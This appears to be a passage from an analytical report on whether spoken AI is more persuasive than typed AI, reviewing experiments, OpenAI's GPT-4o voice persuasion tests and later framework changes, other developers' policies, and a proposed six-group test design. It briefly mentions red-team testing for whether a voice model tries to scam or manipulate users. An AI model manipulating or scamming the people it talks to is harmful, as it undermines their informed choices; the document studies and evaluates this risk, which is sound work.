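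About half the participants returned two months later, after an optional extra session with the same AI. Only the beluga group still chose significantly more sustainable products than the control group. The estimate for the generic avatar was 0.257 (interval −0.244 to 0.757), so we can't tell whether its effect had lasted. With around 50 people left in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

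### Separating the voice from the face

The generic avatar's advantage of about 0.4 products is the combined effect of its face, its voice and the participant's own speech. The experiment would have needed a group that talked to the same AI without seeing an avatar to isolate the effect of the face. The invented averages below show three possible results for that group, all compatible with what the researchers found.

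| Group | Speech does all the work | The face does all the work | The face gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Speech without a face (missing) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Speech with a face | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A company that runs a telephone service could expect the full benefit of the avatar if the first column is right, none of it if the second is right, and a larger benefit than the avatar delivered if the third is right.

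Adding the missing group still wouldn't show whether the AI's voice or the participant's own speech was responsible. In the film experiment by Schindler and colleagues, speaking changed people's choices even though nobody replied, so the participant's speech can't be ruled out as a cause here.

The AI's wording may also have differed between the text and spoken conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the text chatbot's replies, while ElevenLabs' system ran the spoken conversations. An automated classifier found language resembling personal testimony in 10% of the generic avatar's passages, compared with 2% of the text chatbot's. The researchers hadn't checked the classifier against human judgement, so this is only a hint of a difference.

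Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, present a tool that could isolate the effect of an avatar's face. Their software, Deskmate, moves an avatar's mouth in response to the sound from a commercial voice AI. It worked with the voice modes of ChatGPT and Grok. A researcher can randomly assign people to see a moving avatar, a still one or none, while everyone talks to the same AI with the same voice. Hamada and Gu haven't yet tested whether an avatar changes anyone's behaviour.

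Deskmate doesn't hold the conversation constant. A participant who sees a friendly face may open up more, and the AI will then reply differently. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the avatar's total effect, which includes these changes. Hamada and Gu suggest playing the same recorded speech to everyone to find the effect of the face alone, but then the AI could no longer respond to the person.

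### Belief after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 took the opposite side from each person on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and also after each of the AI's four messages.

The standard text group had 32 people and the audio group had 24. People in the audio group could speak to GPT-5 through a cascade and hear its replies read aloud, but they also saw a transcript. A control group of nine people discussed an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

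Both the text and audio groups moved significantly further towards the AI's side than the control group. This is evidence that GPT-5 can persuade people when they hear it and can read along. Because the control group rated the same kind of claims, a drift back from extreme first answers shouldn't explain the result. But all the comparisons depend on the same nine people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

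The study can't show whether audio was better or worse than text, because Moore and colleagues compared the text and audio groups with the control group but not with each other. Text had the smaller p-value (below 0.001, against 0.002 for audio), but p-values also depend on group size and how much results vary within each group. A direct comparison of groups of 24 and 32 people could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.76 or larger, which is 19 points if the standard deviation is 25.

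The researchers also recruited some groups at different times and by quota, and they advise caution in comparing the groups. Everyone in the audio group could read the replies, so the results don't apply to someone listening on the telephone.

The design's limit on reply length is worth copying. In both modalities, the AI had to keep every reply within 300 characters or about 30 seconds of speech, whichever was shorter. That is around 55 words, so its four messages together were shorter than one average reply from the typed AI that faced the expert debaters. Equal limits prevent a chatbot from gaining an advantage simply by giving more information. They also remove an advantage that text would have in an ordinary product.

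Although the number and length of replies were equal across groups, people in the audio group took a median of 12 minutes 13 seconds to complete the study, about three minutes longer than people in the text groups. Researchers have to choose between matching the number of words and matching the time, and that choice could determine which modality appears more persuasive.

Asking people for their beliefs after every message also shows how unevenly they respond. In a separate text group of 84 people, 44 changed their beliefs by only 4 points on average, while the other 40 changed theirs by an average of 44 points. Those 40 moved mostly early in the conversation, then drifted partly back.

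This helps explain why comparisons of modalities need so many people. The gap between the two patterns would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 20 points. It also means that a small average advantage could hide a large effect on a few people. If hearing the AI turned 5 people in every 100 from the first pattern to the second, the average would rise by only

0.05 × (44 − 4) = 2 points.

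Most people who heard the message would have reacted exactly the same way to text. Moore and colleagues warn, however, that repeatedly asking people for their belief can change how they answer.

### Why results from separate studies don't settle it

Comparing a large spoken study with a large typed one would get around these small samples, but it may mislead. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, 616 people rated feminism from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). The spoken AI that argued feminism had not gone far enough moved opinion by 0.96 points relative to the control group, equivalent to 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. Typed AI moved opinions by about 10 points in the British study that Simon described, so speech and text might look equally persuasive.

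But the same voice moved people by only 3.8 points out of 100 when the AI argued the other side. Changing the position made a difference of almost 6 points, which is larger than any plausible effect of modality. The AI also engaged more often with the reasons of people who disagreed with it when it argued the pro-feminist side (83% of conversations, compared with 25% on the other). The researchers had told it only to maintain a position, whereas developers of persuasive AI, and most researchers who test it, instruct it to persuade.

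Comparing results across studies would mix the effect of voice with all of these differences. The same spoken AI could look more or less persuasive than text depending on the topic, side and instructions each study used.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The largest comparison of text and voice is a 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Its 981 participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, either by typing or by talking to a neutral or a more emotionally engaging voice. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. They didn't use ChatGPT to change anyone's mind, so the trial provides no direct evidence on persuasion.

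Voice initially appears to have been better for people than text. Adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT, loneliness scores were 0.04 points lower on a four-point scale in the neutral-voice group than in the text group, and 0.03 points lower in the engaging-voice group. Both voice groups were also less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, by 0.07 and 0.11 points respectively on a five-point scale. These differences were statistically significant but very small.

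Adjusting for usage time is a problem because the modality affected how long people used ChatGPT. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Hamada and Gu explain that adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can undo the benefit of randomising. Suppose that lonelier people chat for longer and that a voice makes everyone chat for longer. If a voice user and a text user both spend six minutes a day, the text user was probably lonelier at the start or has some other reason to talk more. The comparison would therefore favour voice even if voice had no effect on the outcome.

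The trial's own numbers show how much this could matter. Each extra unit of daily use went with 0.03 points more loneliness. If that unit was a minute, as in the researchers' graphs, the overall difference between the neutral voice and text was roughly

−0.04 + 0.03 × (5.56 − 4.35) ≈ 0.00.

For the engaging voice it was about +0.02. The same calculation for emotional dependence gives about +0.05 for the neutral voice and +0.07 for the engaging one, so the apparent benefit of voice becomes a slight harm. These figures are rough because they come from rounded results, but they fit Hamada and Gu's description of a four-week trial with the same three modes, which they say found no significant effect of mode on loneliness or socialising.

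Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, those using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text. People chose how long to use it, though, so heavy users may have differed in other ways. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

The most useful finding for persuasion is probably that voice users spent more time each day than text users, 28% more with the neutral voice and 42% more with the engaging voice. Some of this may reflect the slower pace of speech. Curiosity could also explain some of it, since 70% of participants had never used voice in ChatGPT.

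If the difference lasted, an extra 1.2 minutes a day would come to about 34 minutes over four weeks, more than twice the length of a typical conversation in the expert-persuader experiments. That would give a voice AI more opportunity to persuade, but the eight-week study of occasional, subtle arguments suggests that extra contact has little influence unless the AI uses the time to make a case.

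## Testing the persuasive risk of voice AI before release

In 2024, before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI measured how far the voice could shift people's political preferences. It rated the voice as a lower persuasion risk than the same model's text. OpenAI tested the two in different ways, so the lower rating doesn't show that written AI persuades better.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI ran the test under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks from its most advanced models. The original version covered four kinds of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, with "low" meaning not yet a significant problem. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating, and OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high after it had added safeguards.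 GPT-4o received a medium rating overall because of its persuasive text, and scored low on the other three risks.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips made by people, and conversations with a person |
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
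| Result | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Clips had 78% of the human effect, conversations 65% |
| Rating | Marginally medium | Low |

The voice experiment surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all rated the Senate race safe. OpenAI presumably chose these states to avoid tipping a close election.

OpenAI registered its thresholds in advance, so it couldn't change the cutoff between low and medium after seeing the results. However, the system card doesn't give the thresholds, the effect sizes in points or their margins of error. It also doesn't define "exceeded" for the three comparisons out of 12 that the AI won. If the AI only needed a higher average, one exactly as persuasive as the human writers would win about six, so three would be a poor result. If it needed a statistically significant lead, an equally persuasive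 AI would win three or more by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 (treating the comparisons as independent).

OpenAI surveyed people again a week later and reported an effect of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card what these are percentages of, but little of the effect seems to have lasted. The debriefing can't have caused this, because people heard clips supporting the other side only after completing the second survey.

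In the *Levers* study, by contrast, over a third of the effect of typing with GPT-4o remained after a month. This difference doesn't show that spoken persuasion fades faster, because the *Levers* study measured opinions on specific policies, while the voice experiment measured party preference. People may return more readily to their party preference after a conversation briefly unsettles it.

### Why the ratings don't rank text above voice

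The percentages depend on the human comparison as much as on the AI. Suppose a professional's article moves opinion by 4 points and the AI's text moves it by 4.4, or 110% of the human effect. Suppose also that a conversation with a person moves opinion by 10 points and one with a voice AI moves it by 6.5, or 65%. The voice AI would get the lower rating although it moved opinion 2.1 points more than the text did.

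The same problem affects the comparison between clips and conversations. If human clips moved people by 4 points and human conversations by 8, the AI's effects would be

0.78 × 4 ≈ 3.1 points for clips, and
0.65 × 8 = 5.2 points for conversations.

The AI would have gained 2 points from being able to converse, even though its percentage fell.

The estimated effect of a human benchmark can change a lot even when the message stays the same. Chen and colleagues planned to compare typed AI with a campaign video against raising the US minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. So they used a result from an earlier study, in which a video had raised opposition by 9.7 percentage points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. The AI's effect was 13.6 points, 1.4 times the first estimate and 2.3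 times the second.

OpenAI also measured different outcomes in its two tests, party preference in one and opinion on a single topic in the other. Many people have held a party preference for years, so it is probably harder to change. OpenAI compared the typed chatbot with articles, but the spoken AI with people who could reply.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o's voice in 2024 was no more persuasive than a person using the same format. This matters if the concern is that a campaign will replace its callers with AI. But a campaign could also use AI to make far more calls. A volunteer might have 20 conversations in an evening, while an AI with 65% of the volunteer's effect per conversation could have 1,000, making its total effect more than 30 times as large.

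On the card's web page, OpenAI concluded that the voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". But it had not directly compared text and voice, so it could not know whether the voice added to the persuasive effect of the words. Most of its other audio safety tests couldn't detect such an effect either, because OpenAI scored only a transcript of what GPT-4o had said. Some outside experts who probed the model for weaknesses worried that false information might be more persuasive when spoken, especially if GPT-4o spoke emotively.

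### Persuasion after 2024

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in the framework. For persuasion, it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

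The announcement doesn't identify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It is probably the last, since attitudes can change back. In the expert-persuader experiments, only 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. But a person who regrets a vote or a payment to a scammer the next day may be unable to undo it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI was treating persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem, and that more capable AI might make it neither. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing guidelines.

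Behaviour rules are a poor substitute for measuring how persuasive a model is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow it. Even a model that followed it perfectly could be very persuasive when a user asked it to argue a case. When Chen and colleagues told four companies' models to argue for or against a policy in August 2025, the models complied in every conversation.

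Persuasion was still not on the list in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had promised in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to change the framework further, but the promised changes concerned monitoring, security and alignment.

GPT-Live was an obvious model on which to repeat the 2024 experiment, because it can interrupt, pause and murmur agreement in ways that GPT-4o could not. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports no persuasion experiment, but it includes new voice tests that used real and synthetic recordings of difficult requests. In one category, emotional reliance on the AI, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on the real recordings, compared with 0.88 for the previous voice model, a difference that was not significant. On the synthetic recordings, it scored 0.91, up from the previous model's 0.72.

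These scores measure the model's responses, so they can't show whether listeners became more reliant or changed their minds. OpenAI also had testers look for scams and manipulation. This testing can reveal that a model will try to manipulate someone, but not how often it would succeed.

Developers who build their own products on OpenAI's voice models have more control over how the voice sounds. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents GPT-Realtime-2 as better at adjusting its tone, for example by sounding calm, empathetic or upbeat. The announcement's safety section covers automated checks for harmful content, a ban on deceptive uses and a requirement that people know they are talking to an AI. None of these would stop a developer from disclosing that the voice is an AI and then using it for a legal sales pitch in the most persuasive tone.

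### Other developers and governments

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's policy. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Anthropic took a third position in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Earlier that year it had compared arguments written by its Claude models with arguments written by people, but only in text.

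The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies manipulation but has no legal power to block a release. Its researchers led the *Levers* study, which also used text.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives sounds that people can't perceive as an example of a subliminal technique. People can hear a warm voice, so it wouldn't count as subliminal on that ground. Secretly matching an AI's timbre to the listener's, as Hyun's research suggests a company could, is a harder case because people would hear the voice but not know that the company had chosen it to influence them.

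Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to assessing harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks in their most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The code doesn't require developers to compare speech with text.

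### Separating the parts of a spoken conversation

A good test would randomly assign people from the same pool to text or voice and measure the same outcomes in both. To find out why the results differ, it would also have to separate the effects of the AI's speech, the user's speech, the transcript and the face. Six groups would be enough. The persuasive effects below are invented.

| Group | AI's replies | User's messages | Can reread the AI's replies | Moving face | Effect (points) |
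|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text | Typed | Yes | No | 10.0 |
| B | Speech | Typed | No | No | 11.0 |
| C | Text | Spoken | Yes | No | 10.5 |
| D | Speech | Spoken | No | No | 12.0 |
| E | Speech | Spoken | Yes, in a transcript | No | 12.8 |
| F | Speech | Spoken | No | Yes | 12.2 |

Here, the effect is 1 point larger than in group A when only the AI speaks (group B), and 0.5 points larger when only the user speaks (group C). People in group C should send what they say without editing it, because otherwise they could revise as freely as people who type.

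Changing both sides adds 2 points, which is 0.5 more than the two separate changes combined. Media synchronicity theory could explain the extra half-point, since quick replies help most when both sides can give them. The transcript adds 0.8 points because people can reread it, and the moving face adds 0.2. Media naturalness theory predicts that the face will add less than speech does.

The transcript also helps to interpret the 1-point gain from the AI's speech. People in group B heard a voice but could not reread. If rereading would have added 0.8 points for them too, the sound of the voice added about 1.8 points. A simple comparison of text and voice would show only the net gain of 1 point.

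The control group should discuss an unrelated subject, half by typing and half by speaking, because Schindler and colleagues found that speaking can itself change people's choices. If the control participants who spoke gave different ratings from those who typed, part of the voice AI's apparent effect would have nothing to do with its arguments.

### Identical words and real products

To isolate the effect of sound, the experimenter needs replies written in advance. Participants could ask prepared questions, as in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, and either read or hear the same answer.

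Prepared answers could easily favour speech or text. A paragraph full of figures may work well on a screen but be hard to follow aloud, while a spoken script can seem to lack substance when read. The experimenter could write one set of answers for readers and another for listeners, then present each set as both text and speech. If speech was more persuasive only with the answers written for listeners, its advantage would depend on how well the words suited the channel.

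Another group could see the text appear at speaking speed, to measure the effect of slow delivery. The spoken answers should use several voices, so that the result doesn't depend on a single unusually good or bad voice. With a model like GPT-Realtime-2, the experimenter could also have the same voice deliver the same answer calmly or excitedly, which would isolate the effect of tone.

Prepared answers leave out things that might make voice AI persuasive, such as its ability to react to hesitation. A second comparison should therefore use the real products, each with its usual model, reply length, delays and safeguards. In its safety tests of GPT-Live, OpenAI let the voice model pass harder requests to other models, as it does for ordinary users. A persuasion test should do the same. GPT-Live's safeguards can also steer a reply or end a call, and the test should include any effect this has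 on persuasion.

The two comparisons could give opposite results. Suppose voice is 2 points more persuasive than text when the words are identical, but the real voice product is 1 point less persuasive than the typed one. Something else about the voice product, perhaps its short replies or smaller model, would then be reducing its persuasiveness by 3 points. The product's lower score would be only partly reassuring, because an outside developer might be able to lengthen the replies or choose a larger model.

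The instructions given to a model also affect how persuasive it is. Chen and colleagues told some models simply to persuade and others to persuade with information. For GPT-4.1, the information instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 pp to 12.7 pp. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect was slightly larger with the information instruction (18.2 pp, compared with 16.4 pp). An instruction developed for typed chat could likewise make a voice AI less persuasive. The evaluator should try several instructions for each product in a pilot study, then test the most persuasive one on new participants.

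### Equal time or equal turns

In the test of real products, some people should get the same amount of time in both modalities, and others the same number of turns. Equal time shows how much speech's slower flow of information limits its persuasiveness. Equal turns give both versions the same number of chances to respond to the user, but the spoken conversation will probably last longer. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a typical typed conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which would take about four minutes to speak.

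| Result for voice compared with text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Behind with equal time, level with equal turns | Voice loses by delivering information slowly |
| Level with equal time, ahead with equal turns | Voice needs longer conversations to gain an advantage |
| Behind in both | Speech is harder to follow, or the spoken product's replies are weaker |
| Ahead in both | The voice or the user's own speech helps enough to make up for any lost information |

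The evaluator would still need to check these explanations against what was said. In the second row, for example, the spoken conversations might have contained more claims because they lasted longer, so the evaluator should record the number of claims in each conversation.

### What to measure

Tests should mainly measure attitudes and behaviour, because a conversation can change one without the other. In a test about the driving charge, people could rate the policy out of 100 and then decide whether to sign a real petition. They should answer again after a week and after several months. OpenAI's follow-up after a week was a good idea, but would have been more informative with the same follow-up for text.

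Long follow-ups create an ethical problem when the AI makes false claims. Waiting months to correct them leaves people misinformed, but correcting them immediately prevents evaluators from measuring how long the effect would have lasted. Evaluators could correct false statements of fact straight after the conversation and save the opposing arguments for the end of the follow-up. This would probably reduce the measured persistence, but the comparison between voice and text would stay fair if the corrections were equally strict in both. Everyone should also receive the final debriefing, including people who ignore the follow-up survey.

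Several other measurements would help to explain the results:

- The number and accuracy of the AI's claims would show how much information people received, and whether the AI misled them.
- Ratings of social presence, taken halfway through the conversation, would show whether voice increased the sense of talking to someone.
- The user's word count and number of objections would show whether speaking made people more forthcoming or more argumentative.
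- Questions about the facts afterwards would show whether listeners remembered less than readers.

The main analysis shouldn't adjust for any of these, because the modality can change them. It should also include everyone assigned to a modality, even people who quit a voice conversation after a minute. If mainly sceptical people hang up, leaving them out would make voice look more persuasive than it is.

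A human benchmark is useful as long as text and voice AI are both compared with it. Chen and colleagues showed one group a campaign video on immigration and measured its support on the same scale they used for the AI groups. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the typed AI by 20.3 on average. If the experiment had included a voice group, its result could have been compared with both. The evaluator should publish these effects in percentage points, with their margins of error and the thresholds for each rating, so that readers can see whether "low" means a small effect or only a smaller one than a person's.

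### The case for testing only text

Voice experiments cost more than text ones and are easier to get wrong. Participants need a microphone and a quiet room, and some will refuse to speak. The six groups and two control groups would need about 7,200 people, with 900 in each to detect a 2-point difference. Paying each of them £9 an hour for 20 minutes would cost

7,200 × £3 = £21,600,

before recruitment fees, software and follow-up surveys. A company like OpenAI can easily afford this, and Chen and colleagues recruited more than twice as many people for their two experiments. Staff time and delays to a release are probably bigger obstacles. OpenAI's 2025 update put more emphasis on automated tests for this reason, since it now improves its models so often.

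There is also a good argument for spending the money on text instead. Typed AI has a large persuasive effect, and the choice of model or instructions can change it by several percentage points. In the immigration experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 pp and Grok 4 by 18.8 pp. If voice adds or subtracts only about 2 points, a developer will learn more about the overall danger by testing each new model in text than by testing one model in six formats.

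That argument works only if text results carry over to speech, which someone has to check. GPT-4o's refusals carried over well. When OpenAI converted typed safety tests to audio, the model gave safe answers about as often as it did in text. OpenAI could check this by reading transcripts, because a refusal depends on the model choosing the right words. But persuasion depends on how a person responds to those words, so OpenAI can't test it without listeners.

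A reasonable compromise would be to test every major model in text and compare the real text and voice products whenever the voice system changes substantially. The six-group experiment mainly helps explain differences, so developers wouldn't need to repeat it for every release. They could share its cost, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could run it.

Voice needs its own trigger for testing because it can change while the text model stays the same. OpenAI skipped its self-improvement tests for GPT-Live because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. That reason is sensible for a risk that depends on technical skill, but it would be a weak reason to skip a persuasion test. A less intelligent model might still persuade more people if it has a better voice and speaks to them by phone, where they can't reread what it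 said.
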